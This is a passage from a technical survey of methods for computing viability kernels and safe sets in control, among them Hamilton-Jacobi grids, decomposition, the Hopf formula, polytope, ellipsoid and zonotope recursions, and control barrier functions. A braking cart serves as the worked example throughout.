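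*Quantitative compactness estimates for Hamilton-Jacobi equations* (Ancona, Cannarsa and Nguyen, 2014) studies equations whose Hamiltonian depends only on the gradient and is uniformly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Solutions of these equations become more regular with time, but describing them still takes on the order of ε^(−d) bits when the error includes the average error in the gradient, which a controller needs to choose u. Ancona and colleagues interpret this number as a rough minimum for the operations a solver has to perform. *Compactness estimates for Hamilton-Jacobi equations depending on space* (2015) extends the estimates to Hamiltonians that also depend on position.

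However, the assumption of uniform convexity excludes reachability problems. Their Hamiltonian, max p · f, doubles when the gradient p doubles, so it is linear along every ray from the origin and can't be uniformly convex. The result suggests that smoothing by the dynamics is not a general way to avoid exponential cost, but it doesn't prove this for viability kernels.

### Which claims of breaking the curse are possible

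No algorithm can compute the value function of every Lipschitz problem to accuracy ε in time that grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. Faster hardware, random points and neural networks don't change this. A method can avoid this limit only by handling a smaller class of problems or answering an easier question. For example, if the system never moves, finding the value at one chosen state takes a single query in any dimension.

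One way to restrict the class is to require smoothness. If the functions have r bounded derivatives, the count falls to the order of ε^(−d/r), and Chow and Tsitsiklis expect a similar reduction in their bound. But value functions usually have kinks, as the cart's does, so they often don't have even two derivatives.

Bansal and Tomlin say that the cost of their neural method depends on the complexity of the reachable tube and not directly on the dimension. This is compatible with the lower bounds because that complexity can grow exponentially with dimension for an arbitrary Lipschitz problem, though it may be modest for a particular robot.

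The cart in three-dimensional space is an easy case. If each direction has its own limits and its own control, the value is the smallest of three values, each of which depends on only one position and one velocity. Three tables of 40 KB each can then replace the 4 TB table.

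## Methods that use structure to reach more dimensions

The cart in three-dimensional space needs only three small tables because its directions of motion do not affect one another. A smooth boundary, an order on the states, or linear dynamics with convex constraints can also reduce computation. *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (2018) says that grid-based Hamilton–Jacobi methods handle general dynamics, produce a controller and represent sets flexibly. Methods that scale better usually give up some of these advantages.

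### Storing only the boundary

States well inside a viability kernel are safe and states well outside it are unsafe, so a program needs fine resolution only near the boundary. A *kd-tree* splits a box in half along one coordinate, then splits the halves, and stops splitting a box once it seems to lie entirely inside or outside the kernel. If we divide the braking cart's square into 128 by 128 cells, the kernel's two curved edges pass through only about 190 of the 16,384 cells, and the tree needs its smallest boxes only in those cells.

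The software framework *Viabilitree* stores kernels in this way. It treats the computation as active learning, using the labels it already has to choose which states to test next. Its developers prove that the algorithm converges, but convergence alone does not show whether the computed kernel is too large or too small at a given resolution. Leaving out the interior lowers the exponent by only one, so a tree for six state variables is roughly as large as a grid for five.

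Chapel and Deffuant keep the grid but replace the stored labels with a support vector machine, a classifier that fits a smooth function whose sign separates the two labels. Starting from the target, they repeatedly add grid points to the set of states that can reach it. As before, h is the greatest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, and one time step multiplies distances by at most μ. The inner variant adds a grid point only if some control takes it at least μh inside the current set, so every state within h of that point also lands in the set under the same control. The outer variant also adds grid points that some control takes to within μh of the set.

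The classifier must preserve this caution. In the inner variant, every state it accepts must lie within h of an accepted grid point, and every state it rejects must lie within some fixed multiple of h of a rejected one. The outer variant swaps these requirements. A support vector machine may violate them, so each fit needs a separate check. The fitted function is compact, and standard optimisation methods can use it to search for the control, which helps when there are many control variables. But training still requires a label for every grid point. The two test problems each have two state variables, with 41 and 51 grid points per axis.

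A more accurate description of the kernel's boundary reduces the number of grid points needed. The simplest description gives each state the label of the nearest grid point, so the boundary can be wrong by about half the grid spacing. *Resistars*, short for recursive simplex stars, build the boundary from flat pieces, which are line segments in two dimensions, triangles in three, and their counterparts in higher dimensions. *Approximating Backstop Viability Kernels* (Deffuant, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) gives an error of order n⁻² for resistars and n⁻¹ for nearest neighbours, where n is the number of grid points per axis.

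The cart's edge x = 1 − v²/2 shows why the error scales with the square of the grid spacing. A straight segment between two points of this curve, a distance Δ apart in v, deviates from it by at most Δ²/8. With Δ = 0.5 this is 0.03, while a nearest-neighbour boundary can be off by 0.25. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 requires about 1,000 points per axis with nearest neighbours but only 32 with flat pieces. In six dimensions, that is 10¹⁸ points compared with 10⁹. The number of points still grows exponentially with dimension, and the advantage of flat pieces can disappear at a corner of the kernel.

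The segments lie inside the cart's kernel because the kernel's edge bulges outward. Where an edge curves inward, the segments would lie outside the kernel and include false-safe states, so flat pieces guarantee neither an inner nor an outer approximation. The theorem of Deffuant and colleagues concerns the backstop viability kernel, a particular controlled invariant set that equals the viability kernel in their examples. Under certain conditions, their algorithm returns the same set as fitting the surface directly to the true one, so errors do not build up from pass to pass.

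### Splitting a system into parts

In *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel*, Kaynama and Oishi (2013) prove that a linear system can be split into parts without error under three conditions. No part's state may appear in another part's equations. Each part must have its own controls, with limits that do not depend on the other parts' controls. The constraint set K must be a product of sets, one constraining each part. The viability kernel is then the product of the parts' kernels.

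Their counterexample shows that the product of separately computed kernels can include unsafe states when the variables share a control. Two variables follow x₁' = x₁ + u and x₂' = x₂ − u, with x₁, x₂ and u all between −1 and 1. Either variable alone can stay within its limits from any start, so the product of the two kernels is the whole square. But at the corner (1, 1), keeping x₁ within its limits requires u = −1, while keeping x₂ within its limits requires u = 1. More generally, u cancels out of the sum x₁ + x₂, which grows exponentially unless it is zero. The true kernel is therefore only the diagonal x₁ = −x₂, and almost every state in the computed square is false-safe.

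A shared control is less of a problem when the system must avoid a box than when it must stay inside one. Suppose a car must not be inside a rectangular obstacle at time T. Failure is unavoidable exactly when every control puts x within the obstacle's x-range at that time and every control puts y within its y-range. Two separate computations, one per coordinate, can check this even though the same steering wheel affects both. Staying inside a box requires a single control that keeps both coordinates in range, and separate computations cannot establish that one exists. Over a whole time interval, even avoidance needs more care, because different controls may hit the obstacle at different times.

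In *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016) split nonlinear systems into parts that share states, controls and disturbances. They report that this makes computation orders of magnitude faster without adding approximation error for this class of systems. The result can be slightly conservative when the disturbance is adversarial.

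Kaynama and Oishi also treat linear systems in which one part drives the other:

x₁' = A₁x₁ + B₁u, x₂' = A₂x₂ + Δx₁.

One method splits the system into a leading part x₁ and a following part x₂, and computes the kernel of x₁ on its own. For x₂, it treats x₁ as an adversary that can take any value from which the leading part could still respect its limits for the remaining time. No control acts on x₂ directly, so the method keeps only the values of x₂ from which it stays within its limits whatever the adversary does. The product of the two sets is an inner approximation of the full kernel, because the real x₁ is only one of the adversary's options. Giving the adversary a smaller set of values could invalidate this guarantee.

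The braking cart has this form, with v leading and x following. The velocity can always stay within its limits, so the adversary may hold v at 1 or −1 for the whole horizon T, and the computed set keeps only positions with |x| ≤ 1 − T. At T = 1 this leaves the line x = 0, while the true safe set covers 11/12 of the square. The approximation is valid but almost useless, because the adversary can keep v at full speed even when the cart brakes. If the position changed at 0.1v instead of v, the same horizon would remove only a tenth of each half of the rail. The method therefore suits weakly coupled systems.

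### The modified Riccati transformation

Most linear systems are not in this one-way form, so Kaynama and Oishi change coordinates to produce it. They first replace x₂ with x₂ + Lx₁, choosing the matrix L so that the control cancels out of the new variable. They then subtract a multiple of the new variable from x₁, so the leading part no longer depends on the following part. Both steps involve a quadratic matrix equation called a Riccati equation. A free parameter in the transformation lets the user reduce the remaining coupling.

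L exists only if the control acts on x₂ through the same combinations of inputs as on x₁. The Riccati equations may also have no solution, though they are more likely to have one when part of the system is much slower than the rest. K must also be a product of sets in the new coordinates. If it isn't, the user must approximate it from inside with several products and solve the problem for each one separately.

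One test case is a cart with two upright pendulums of different lengths, where a single force has to balance both. The four state variables are the two angles and their rates of change. Subtracting about a seventh of one pendulum's angular velocity from the other's cancels the force, which leaves two systems with two variables each. With 41 grid points per axis and a horizon of 3 seconds, the split computation took 4.27 seconds, compared with 1,098 seconds for the full grid. It found 74% of the full set's volume.

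The other test uses random matrices and has six state variables and two controls, and one half of the system is ten times slower than the other. Two three-dimensional computations with 151 points per axis took an hour and 350 MB of memory. Storing the full grid would have taken about 380 TB, so there is no full solution against which to measure how much of the safe set the method missed. In both tests, Kaynama and Oishi chose a K that is a product in the new coordinates, which avoids the loss from fitting products into a given constraint set.

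These are inner approximations only for horizons of 3 and 2 seconds, so they could still contain false-safe states. The theorem also assumes that the kernels for the parts are exact, but Kaynama and Oishi compute them with ToolboxLS, whose numerical error can make them too large or too small.

The system can be split again, for example from six variables into three pairs. But only one of the parts then has any control, and every additional adversary makes the result more cautious. Kaynama and Oishi leave open how to calculate this loss.

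### Dynamics that preserve an order

If two carts use the same control and one starts no further to the right and no faster to the right than the other, it will always remain no further to the right and no faster to the right. Full braking reduces the rightward velocity at least as much as any other control. A program can therefore determine whether a cart can avoid the right-hand wall by simulating only full braking.

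De Lara, Gajardo and Vicencio (2020), in *Comparison Theorem for Viability Kernels via Conic Preorders*, generalise this argument to systems with many variables. They mention fish-stock models, which divide a population by age and often have more than ten variables. They order states using a convex cone Q, so that state b is at least as good as state a if b − a lies in Q. For the cart, Q contains the directions in which neither x nor v increases. A cone can also compare combinations of variables, such as the sum of two populations. The order is called a *preorder* because two different states may each be at least as good as the other.

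The theorem has two conditions:

- If two copies of the system start in order and use the same control, they stay in order.
- There is a rule φ that replaces each control u with another control φ(u), and at every state the new velocity is at least as good as the old one.

If the order specifies for each variable whether more or less of it is better, the first condition can be checked from the signs of derivatives. Improving one variable must never worsen the rate of change of another. The second condition is useful when φ maps all the controls to only a few. For the cart, φ(u) = −1 for every u, so −1 is the only control left to consider.

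De Lara and colleagues then enlarge the constraint set K by adding every state that is at least as good as some state in K. They prove that the kernel of the enlarged set under the reduced controls contains the true kernel, so the method gives an outer approximation. The approximation is exact if K already contains all those states and the replacement controls are allowed there.

With only the right-hand wall, the method is exact for the cart. When all the cart's limits apply, the enlargement drops the left-hand wall and the limit on leftward speed, so the method counts a cart at x = −1 and v = −0.5 as safe. Reversing the order and using full acceleration to the right gives a second outer approximation. The states of K in both approximations form exactly the kernel, because a cart that has stopped can remain where it is. In general, an intersection of outer approximations is only an outer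 approximation.

In the exact case, proving that one state is safe also proves that every better state is safe. If φ leads to a single constant control, testing a state takes one simulation, which requires little computation even with many variables. For an infinite horizon, one must also show that the system stays safe after the simulation ends, for example because the cart comes to rest.

De Lara and colleagues apply their theorem to dengue control. Mosquitoes infected with the bacterium *Wolbachia* transmit the virus less well, so health authorities can release infected larvae to displace the uninfected population. The four state variables are the numbers of larvae and adults in the infected and uninfected populations. States with more infected and fewer uninfected mosquitoes rank as more favourable, and competition between the two populations preserves this order. Releasing larvae at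 the maximum rate is the best control in this order, so it would be the only control to check if the only constraint were a ceiling on uninfected adults.

### The Hopf formula

Some Hamilton–Jacobi equations have a formula for the value at a single state, with no need for values at neighbouring states. Darbon and Osher (2016), in *Algorithms for Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality for Certain Hamilton-Jacobi Equations*, use one that goes back to Eberhard Hopf. The equation is

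∂φ/∂t + H(∇φ) = 0, with φ(s, 0) = J(s),

where t is the time remaining and J is a convex function. H may depend on the gradient but not on the state. The Hopf formula is

φ(s, t) = max over p of { p·s − J*(p) − tH(p) },

with J*(p) = max over s of { p·s − J(s) }.

The maximisation is over a vector p with as many components as the state. If H is convex, an optimisation program cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is not global. When the best p is unique, it is also the gradient of φ, so one calculation gives both the value of φ and the gradient a controller needs to choose u.

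At t = 0 the formula returns the largest convex function that does not exceed J, so it can be correct only if J is convex. If J measured the distance to two separate obstacles, the formula would fill in the gap between them. When H is convex, Darbon and Osher avoid this problem by solving for each convex piece of J separately and taking the smallest value. The computation time is proportional to the number of pieces, which may be large for a complicated set.

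For linear dynamics, a change of variables removes the state's own drift, and an integral of H over time replaces tH. For the cart, let J = max(|x|, |v|) − 1, which is the margin with its sign reversed, so it is positive outside K. The value φ is then the smallest J that any control can achieve at the final time. From x = 0.6 and v = 1, the cart would drift to x = 1.6 after one unit of time, and the control can reduce this by at most 0.5. For p = (1, 0), J*(p) is 1, so the formula gives 1.6 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.1. No other p gives a larger value, so the best margin is −0.1, which matches the grid-based calculation but is found without a grid.

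Each trial p gives a lower bound on φ. In this example φ is the negative of the margin, so a program that stops too early overstates the margin and may accept unsafe states as safe. But a positive result for any p proves that the cart cannot be in K at that time. For an adversary trying to steer a vehicle into a convex obstacle, J is the margin itself, so stopping early gives a conservative result.

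When the system has both a control and an adversary, H is generally no longer convex and the search can get stuck. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the field, describes a version for linear systems that changes one coordinate of p at a time and restarts from several initial points.

The formula also tests only whether the system can be in K at the final time, whereas viability requires it to stay in K throughout. A program can repeat the calculation for many final times. If the system cannot be in K at one of these times, the starting state is outside the viability kernel. But even if the system can reach K at each time, no single control may work for all of them, so the procedure gives an outer approximation of the kernel. *A Computationally Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Formula for State-Constrained Optimal Control Problems* (2021) addresses problems with constraints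 along the path.

Darbon and Osher solve the optimisation by handling J* and H in alternating steps until the answers agree. They measured the average computing time per state over a million random states and times on one core of a laptop. The table gives the fastest and slowest combinations of J and H that they tested.

| State variables | Fastest combination | Slowest combination |
|---|---|---|
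| 4 | 0.064 µs | 20 µs |
| 8 | 0.070 µs | 109 µs |
| 12 | 0.087 µs | 324 µs |
| 16 | 0.092 µs | 692 µs |

In the slowest combination, quadrupling the number of variables multiplies the running time by 35. This is consistent with polynomial growth, though Darbon and Osher say only that the growth appears to be polynomial. These tests are also easier than most control problems, because the available velocities are the same at every state. Even the braking cart needs the version for linear dynamics, which Darbon and Osher left for later work.

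The formula avoids the exponential lower bounds because it solves an easier problem, computing the value at a single state. At 10 µs per state, filling a six-dimensional grid with 100 points per axis would take almost four months on one core. A controller, however, needs only the value and gradient at its present state. For tasks that need many states, *Perspectives on characteristics based curse-of-dimensionality-free numerical approaches for solving Hamilton-Jacobi equations* (2017) points out that the calculations are independent and so easy to run in parallel. In one of Darbon and Osher's 16-variable tests, using 16 cores instead of one reduced the time per state from 324 to 22 µs.

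*Time-Optimal Collaborative Guidance Using the Generalized Hopf Formula* (2017) uses a four-dimensional game of capture the flag to justify avoiding grids. A grid solver took up to four minutes with 30 points per axis, and an hour with 45 points and higher accuracy. Solvers on graphics cards now handle four-dimensional grids in a fraction of a second, so the Hopf formula's main advantage is in problems with too many dimensions for a grid to fit in memory.

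### Linear envelopes for nonlinear systems

*Conservative Linear Envelopes for Nonlinear, High-Dimensional, Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Sharpless, Chow and Herbert, 2024) extends this approach to nonlinear systems. It replaces the dynamics with a linear model and treats the difference between the two as an adversary. If the adversary is strong enough to produce every possible difference, a control that works against it also works for the nonlinear system. The resulting safe set lies inside the true one, as long as the bound on the difference holds wherever the system goes.

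How much the method loses depends on the linear model. Suppose air resistance helps slow the braking cart, so that v' = u − 0.1v|v|. From v = 1 the cart now stops within 0.477, so its last safe position is 0.523. A linear model that ignores air resistance is off by up to 0.1. The adversary may use this error to push the cart forward, although real air resistance only slows it, and the last safe position falls to 0.444. The model v' = u − 0.1v is off by at most 0.025 and gives 0.520, almost the exact value.

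For strongly nonlinear systems, a single linear model may not be close enough over the whole of K, and the adversary can then become so strong that no state remains safe. Adding the adversary also makes H nonconvex in general, so the optimisation may need several starting points. *Spectral Koopman-Hopf Formula for Reachability with Adversary* (2026) instead applies the Hopf formula to nonlinear dynamics using Koopman theory, which describes a nonlinear system through functions of its state that evolve linearly. When a finite list of such functions only approximates the dynamics, a safety proof still needs a bound on the remaining error.

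## Ellipsoids, polytopes and other simple shapes

The Hopf formula avoids a grid by treating one state at a time. Another way to avoid a grid is to describe a whole set of states with a short list of numbers and compute how the dynamics move the set. An ellipsoid in 20 dimensions takes 230 numbers, 20 for its centre and 210 for its size and orientation. Most methods of this kind need linear dynamics and convex constraints, because a linear map turns an ellipsoid into another ellipsoid and a *polytope* (a bounded convex set with flat sides) into another polytope.

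### The polytope recursion

Suppose that a linear system moves in steps, s⁺ = As + Bu, and that the constraint set K and the control set U are polytopes. Let Reach(P) be the set of states from which some control leads into P in one step. The recursion is

K₀ = K, Kₙ₊₁ = K ∩ Reach(Kₙ).

Intersecting Reach(Kₙ) with K gives the same sets as Saint-Pierre's deletion rule, which intersects Reach(Kₙ) with the current set Kₙ. *Lagrangian methods for approximating the viability kernel in high-dimensional systems* (Maidens, Kaynama and colleagues, 2013) uses K because it has no approximation error and usually has a simpler shape than Kₙ.

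A program can store a polytope as a list of linear inequalities. To find Reach(Kₙ), it writes the inequalities for the next state in terms of s and u, adds the limits on u, and eliminates u. Each inequality that involves u gives either an upper or a lower bound on it. A suitable control exists exactly when every lower bound is at most every upper bound, so the program pairs each lower bound with each upper bound.

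For the braking cart with u held constant over a step of length 1, the next state is x⁺ = x + v + u/2, v⁺ = v + u. The upper bounds on u are 1, 1 − v and 2(1 − x − v), and the lower bounds are −1, −1 − v and −2(1 + x + v). An allowed u exists when every lower bound is at most every upper bound, which gives nine inequalities. Only two of them, x + v ≤ 1.5 and x + v ≥ −1.5, cut anything off the square. The second pass cuts off nothing, so the recursion stops with a hexagon of area 3.75.

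Shorter steps produce more sides. If 1/ρ is a whole number, pass n adds the line x + tv = 1 + t²/2 with t = nρ, and its mirror image. This line is tangent to the kernel's curved edge at v = t. After 1/ρ passes, further tangents do not cut the remaining part of the square, so the recursion stops. With ρ = 0.1, the result has 24 sides, and its area exceeds that of the true kernel by ρ²/12, or about 0.0008. The extra states are false-safe because the discrete model does not account for the cart's motion between steps.

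In more dimensions, the number of inequalities can grow quickly. If half of m inequalities bound u from above and half from below, elimination produces m²/4 new ones. A six-dimensional box with one control starts with 14 inequalities, 12 for the next state and two for the control. If none were redundant, three eliminations would increase the number to 49, then 600, then 90,000. A program can delete redundant inequalities, but it has to solve an optimisation problem to test each one.

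Storing the polytope's corners makes Reach easier to compute but intersections harder, and converting between corners and inequalities is slow. Maidens and colleagues found the polytope method infeasible above four dimensions. Gupta, Köroğlu and Falcone fix the polytope's complexity in advance so that it can't grow (*Computation of robust control invariant sets with predefined complexity for uncertain systems*).

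The recursion may also never stop. For the system s⁺ = 2s + u with |s| ≤ 1 and |u| ≤ 0.5, the kernel is the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, but the passes give intervals of half-width 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, all too large. Working outward from a small controlled invariant set avoids this problem. Starting from the point 0 and repeatedly adding the states that can be steered into the current set gives half-widths of 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on. Each of these intervals is an inner approximation, so the program can stop at any time.

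### Ellipsoids

The recursion works with any shape for which a program can compute Reach and intersections, either exactly or as inner approximations. If every step gives an inner approximation, the final set is also an inner approximation.

For continuous time, Maidens and colleagues, like Kaynama and colleagues, first shrink K by ρM, where M is the maximum speed, to cover the time between samples. For the cart, the polytope recursion then ends with 82% of the true kernel's area when ρ = 0.1 and 98% when ρ = 0.01.

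Describing an ellipsoid takes the same number of parameters however many steps the program computes. But the intersection of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, and neither is the set Reach(Kₙ) when Kₙ and the control set are ellipsoids. The program therefore replaces each result with an ellipsoid that fits inside it, and the states lost at each step add up. To recover some of these states, it repeats the computation with ellipsoids that fit closely in different directions and takes their union. Maidens and colleagues tried this on a double integrator with tighter limits than the cart's. The computation took 105 seconds with five directions and 280 seconds with 20, but the extra directions gave only a limited improvement.

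For the cart, an ellipse inside the square K can cover at most 86% of the kernel's area. The largest such ellipse is the unit disc, with area π, while the kernel has area 11/3. Under the control u = −x, x² + v² changes at the rate 2xv + 2vu = 0, so the cart circles the origin in the plane of x and v. Since |u| never exceeds 1 in the unit disc, the disc is controlled invariant.

A polygon can cover more of the kernel. The hexagon with corners (−1, 1), (0.5, 1), (1, 0) and their reflections through the origin lies inside the kernel and covers 95% of it, but it is not controlled invariant. Near (0.5, 1), even under full braking, the cart leaves through the hexagon's slanted side and enters the strip between that side and the kernel's curved edge.

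### When lost volume matters

The largest ball in a cube touches every face but misses the corners, and in high dimensions nearly all of the cube's volume is near the corners. The ball fills 79% of the cube in two dimensions, 8% in six and 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ of it in 20.

Ten carts on separate rails have 20 state variables, and their joint kernel is the product of the ten single-cart kernels. The largest ellipsoid in this kernel is the 20-dimensional unit ball, which covers 6 × 10⁻⁸ of the kernel's volume, whereas the product of ten unit discs covers 21%. Both sets are controlled invariant under the same rule, u = −x for each cart, so almost all of the loss comes from using one ellipsoid for ten unrelated systems.

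Volume can make a loss look worse than it is. Shrinking a 20-dimensional set by 5% in every direction removes 64% of its volume, although each variable keeps 95% of its range. Similarly, a cube with the same volume as the 20-dimensional unit ball has sides 42% as long as those of the smallest cube containing the ball.

How well the ball replaces the cube in practice depends on where the system goes. The ball serves almost as well if disturbances push one variable at a time away from the centre, since that variable can still go as far as 1, but it is far too small if a disturbance pushes all 20 variables at once. For example, a state with every variable at 0.25 lies outside the ball, even though each variable is only a quarter of the way to its limit.

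The consequences also depend on what happens when the state leaves the computed set. If leaving it triggers an alarm or a backup controller, a small inner set causes needless interventions but does not cause unsafe states to be classified as safe.

### Support vectors

The *support function* of a convex set gives, for each direction ℓ, the largest value of ℓ · s over all points s in the set, and a *support vector* is a point that attains it. For the cart's kernel and ℓ = (1, 1), the largest value of x + v is 1.5, at x = 0.5, v = 1. The whole kernel therefore satisfies x + v ≤ 1.5, and the point (0.5, 1) belongs to it. A program can repeat this for many directions, then combine the inequalities into an outer polytope and take the convex hull of the points as an inner polytope.

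The operations in the recursion have simple counterparts for support functions. When sets add, their support functions add, and a linear map of the set only changes the direction ℓ. The intersection of A and B has the support function

σ(ℓ) = min over w of { σ_A(ℓ − w) + σ_B(w) }.

Applying this rule separately at every step would need exponentially many evaluations. Maidens and colleagues instead combine all n steps into one convex optimisation problem with nd variables, where d is the dimension, and solve it once for each direction.

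Mitchell estimates from experiments that the computation per direction grows with d² for support vectors and d³ for ellipsoids. He considers support vectors more accurate, but in 2015 they worked only in discrete time, could not handle an adversary and did not yield a controller. They can also be ill-defined when a set has flat sides. For example, in the direction ℓ = (1, 0), every point on the side x = 1 of the cart's kernel is a support vector.

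Maidens and colleagues apply the method to the anaesthetic propofol in children. Three state variables describe drug concentrations in different parts of the body, and three more approximate a half-minute delay before the drug takes effect. The model covers a 90-minute operation in steps of a quarter of a minute, so each direction requires an optimisation over 2,160 variables. Computing 18 directions took 693 seconds. The results showed that a patient with too little of the drug in the slowest-responding tissues cannot be kept within the limits at the permitted infusion rate, which is why anaesthetists begin with a large dose.

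They replace the six-dimensional box of limits with the largest aligned ellipsoid inside it, which discards 92% of the box's volume before the computation starts. The loss is less serious than it sounds because three of the six variables only represent the delay and have very loose limits. For the three concentrations alone, the corresponding ellipsoid fills 52% of their three-dimensional box.

The second example is a metal rod heated at one end, with the temperatures at 20 points as its state variables. The temperatures must stay in a 20-dimensional sphere. The method took 425 seconds for 120 directions, 12 in each of ten planes. Maidens and colleagues plot two of these planes, and the inner and outer polytopes look almost identical in both.

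In 20 dimensions, however, the inner and outer polytopes differ greatly in volume. If the true kernel were the whole sphere, the convex hull of the 120 support vectors would fill about a billionth of it, and the outer polytope would have 4.6 million times the sphere's volume. The method therefore gives precise limits in the chosen directions but leaves most combinations of the 20 temperatures undecided.

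### Sampling the boundary

Kaynama and colleagues find boundary points by following rays from a known safe state. Their program picks a random direction, finds where the ray leaves K, and repeatedly halves the segment to locate the last safe state on it. When the limits are linear inequalities, each test solves a linear program to look for a safe plan. The convex hull of the safe states found this way is the inner polytope. The program can also build an outer polytope by moving a plane inward from the edge of K until it meets a state that passes the test.

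This method has been applied to a drone with 12 state variables, sampled ten times per second over a two-second horizon. Each corner of the inner polytope took about 3 seconds to compute, and each side of the outer one about 5. The largest inner polytope has 3,000 corners, which would take about two and a half hours to compute one at a time, but the computations are independent and can run in parallel.

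Polytopes are still subject to the curse of dimensionality, because higher dimensions require many more corners. In d dimensions, the volume error caused by using only N corners shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/(d−1)). Halving this error takes 1.4 times as many corners in two dimensions, 45 times as many in 12 and 724 times as many in 20. Kaynama and colleagues cite a result showing that no method that samples boundary points can improve this rate.

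The drone's guarantee applies to a linear model of flight near hover, although the constraint set allows tilts of up to 45 degrees. A linear model replaces the sine of the tilt with the angle itself, which is 11% too large at 45 degrees. The method does not account for this error, so the inner polytope may contain states that are unsafe for the real drone.

### Zonotopes

A *zonotope* is the set of points c + Gλ, where c is its centre, G is a matrix and each component of λ lies between −1 and 1. The columns of G are its *generators*. For example, the hexagon of area 3.75 from the polytope recursion is centred at the origin and has generators (0.75, 0), (0.25, −0.25) and (0, 0.75). A 20-dimensional cube has over a million corners, but as a zonotope it needs only 20 generators.

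A program adds two zonotopes by adding their centres and combining their lists of generators. It applies a linear map by multiplying c and G by the map's matrix. Both operations are exact, but an intersection of zonotopes is generally not a zonotope. Mitchell and colleagues therefore fix the directions of the generators and use convex optimisation to choose their lengths, so that the whole zonotope remains safe over the chosen horizon.

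*Constrained zonotopes* also require λ to satisfy a set of linear equations. They can represent any polytope, and their intersections are again constrained zonotopes. A program can keep the control as an extra component of λ instead of eliminating it, which avoids increasing the number of inequalities. Vinod, Weiss and Di Cairano (2024) use this approach for linear systems with disturbances in *Projection-free computation of robust controllable sets with constrained zonotopes*. For a system with 100 state variables, their method takes under 15 seconds on a standard computer to compute an inner approximation of the set of states that can reach a target in 20 steps while satisfying the constraints.

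If the target is controlled invariant despite the disturbances, the system can stay safe forever after reaching it, so the computed states all lie in the viability kernel. But we cannot infer from the running time how much of the kernel the computed set covers, and checking whether a state belongs to this set generally requires solving a linear program.

### Sets that a controller tests as it runs

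A controller can also work without a stored set. A *predictive controller* repeatedly plans several steps ahead and carries out the first step of each plan. If every plan must stay in K and end in a small controlled invariant set, the states for which such a plan exists also form a controlled invariant set, because after one step the rest of the plan still works and can be extended inside the small set. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses this set of states in a version that allows for disturbances.

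If the cart's plans must end at rest, a horizon of 1 is long enough for the controller to accept every state in the kernel. With a horizon of 0.5, it accepts only the states with |v| ≤ 0.5, which make up 53% of the kernel. The boundary can be curved and doesn't need to be stored, but the controller must solve an optimisation problem at every step.

*A Scalable Controlled Set Invariance Framework with Practical Safety Guarantees* builds on a simpler version, in which a fixed backup controller brings the system to the small set. For the cart, this controller could brake to a stop.

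### Nonlinear systems

Zonotope methods can handle nonlinear dynamics much as Sharpless and colleagues do, by using a linear model and treating its error as an adversarial disturbance. The model is linearised around an equilibrium and becomes less accurate further from it, so the error bound grows with the size of the set.

In the system x' = x − x³ + u with |x| ≤ 1 and |u| ≤ 0.5, the cubic term pushes the state back toward 0, and the viability kernel is the whole interval from −1 to 1. The linear model x' = x + u has an error of at most r³ on the interval |x| ≤ r. The method treats this error as a disturbance that can push outward at full strength, so it can prove safety only if r + r³ ≤ 0.5. The largest such r is about 0.42, which covers less than half of the kernel.

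In *Scalable Computation of Robust Control Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Systems*, Schäfer, Gruber and Althoff (2024) enlarge a zonotope step by step, choosing the lengths of its generators and a controller together. They aim to maximise its volume, but in d dimensions the exact formula sums over every choice of d generators. With 100 generators in 20 dimensions, the formula has about 5 × 10²⁰ terms, so for larger systems they maximise the volume of a simpler zonotope inside the set.

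The optimisation uses approximate trajectories, so its result is only a candidate. A separate calculation encloses every trajectory that starts in the candidate set, for every allowed disturbance. If all of them stay in K throughout one sampling interval and end it inside the candidate set, the same argument applies at the next sample, so the set is safe for ever. This proof covers both the nonlinear model and the time between samples, while neither the drone's polytope nor the drug-dosing example covers both.

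*Computing Robust Control Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Systems Using Polynomial Controller Synthesis* (Schäfer and Althoff, 2024) keeps the quadratic terms of the dynamics and bounds only the rest. It also lets the centre of the zonotope move. The table gives the running times of the linear method from the earlier paper and the gain in volume from the later one. The last column converts this gain into an average factor per dimension.

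| System | State variables | Time, linear method | Volume gain | Gain per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with nonlinear forces | 2 | 3.9 s | 2.3 × | 1.5 × |
| Cart with a pole to balance | 4 | 63 s | 7.3 × | 1.6 × |
| Pendubot | 4 | not verified | 126 × | 3.3 × |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 47 s | 6.5 × | 1.4 × |
| Chain of five masses | 10 | 61 s | 1,009 × | 2.0 × |
| Chain of ten masses | 20 | 124 s | – | – |

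A thousandfold gain in volume in ten dimensions means the set is about twice as wide in each direction. But each optimisation for the five masses took 128.5 seconds instead of 1.9.

The number of state variables does not reliably indicate how hard these problems are. The chain of ten masses has many state variables, but each mass has its own control. The pendubot, a two-link arm with a motor at only one joint, has four state variables, yet the linear method could not verify a set for it in the first paper. Both methods succeeded in the second paper's tests.

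None of these results shows how close the zonotope comes to the largest possible set. *Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (Brown, Khajenejad and colleagues, 2023) gives such a guarantee for discrete-time systems in which the control enters linearly. Its inner approximation comes within a stated robustness margin of the largest controlled invariant set. But the approximation consists of grid cells, which according to Schäfer and Althoff restricts the method to systems with few state variables.

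## Barrier functions and polynomial certificates

Zonotopes and ellipsoids are convex, while an inequality h(s) ≥ 0 can also describe sets with dents and holes. A differentiable function h is a *control barrier function* if the set where h ≥ 0 lies in K and at each of its points some allowed control u satisfies

∇h(s) · f(s, u) ≥ −α(h(s)).

The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes under u. The function α is increasing with α(0) = 0, for example α(h) = ah with a > 0.

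On the edge of the set, h = 0, so some available velocity does not make h fall. This is the tangency condition from Nagumo's 1942 paper, which *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) describes as the foundation of the field. Inside the set, h may fall, but with α(h) = ah it never drops below h(0)e^(−at), which stays positive. The set is therefore controlled invariant, so any valid h gives an inner approximation of the viability kernel, though it may be a crude one. For the braking cart, h = 1 − x² − v² gives the unit disc, which covers 86% of the kernel's area, but a much smaller disc would be just as valid.

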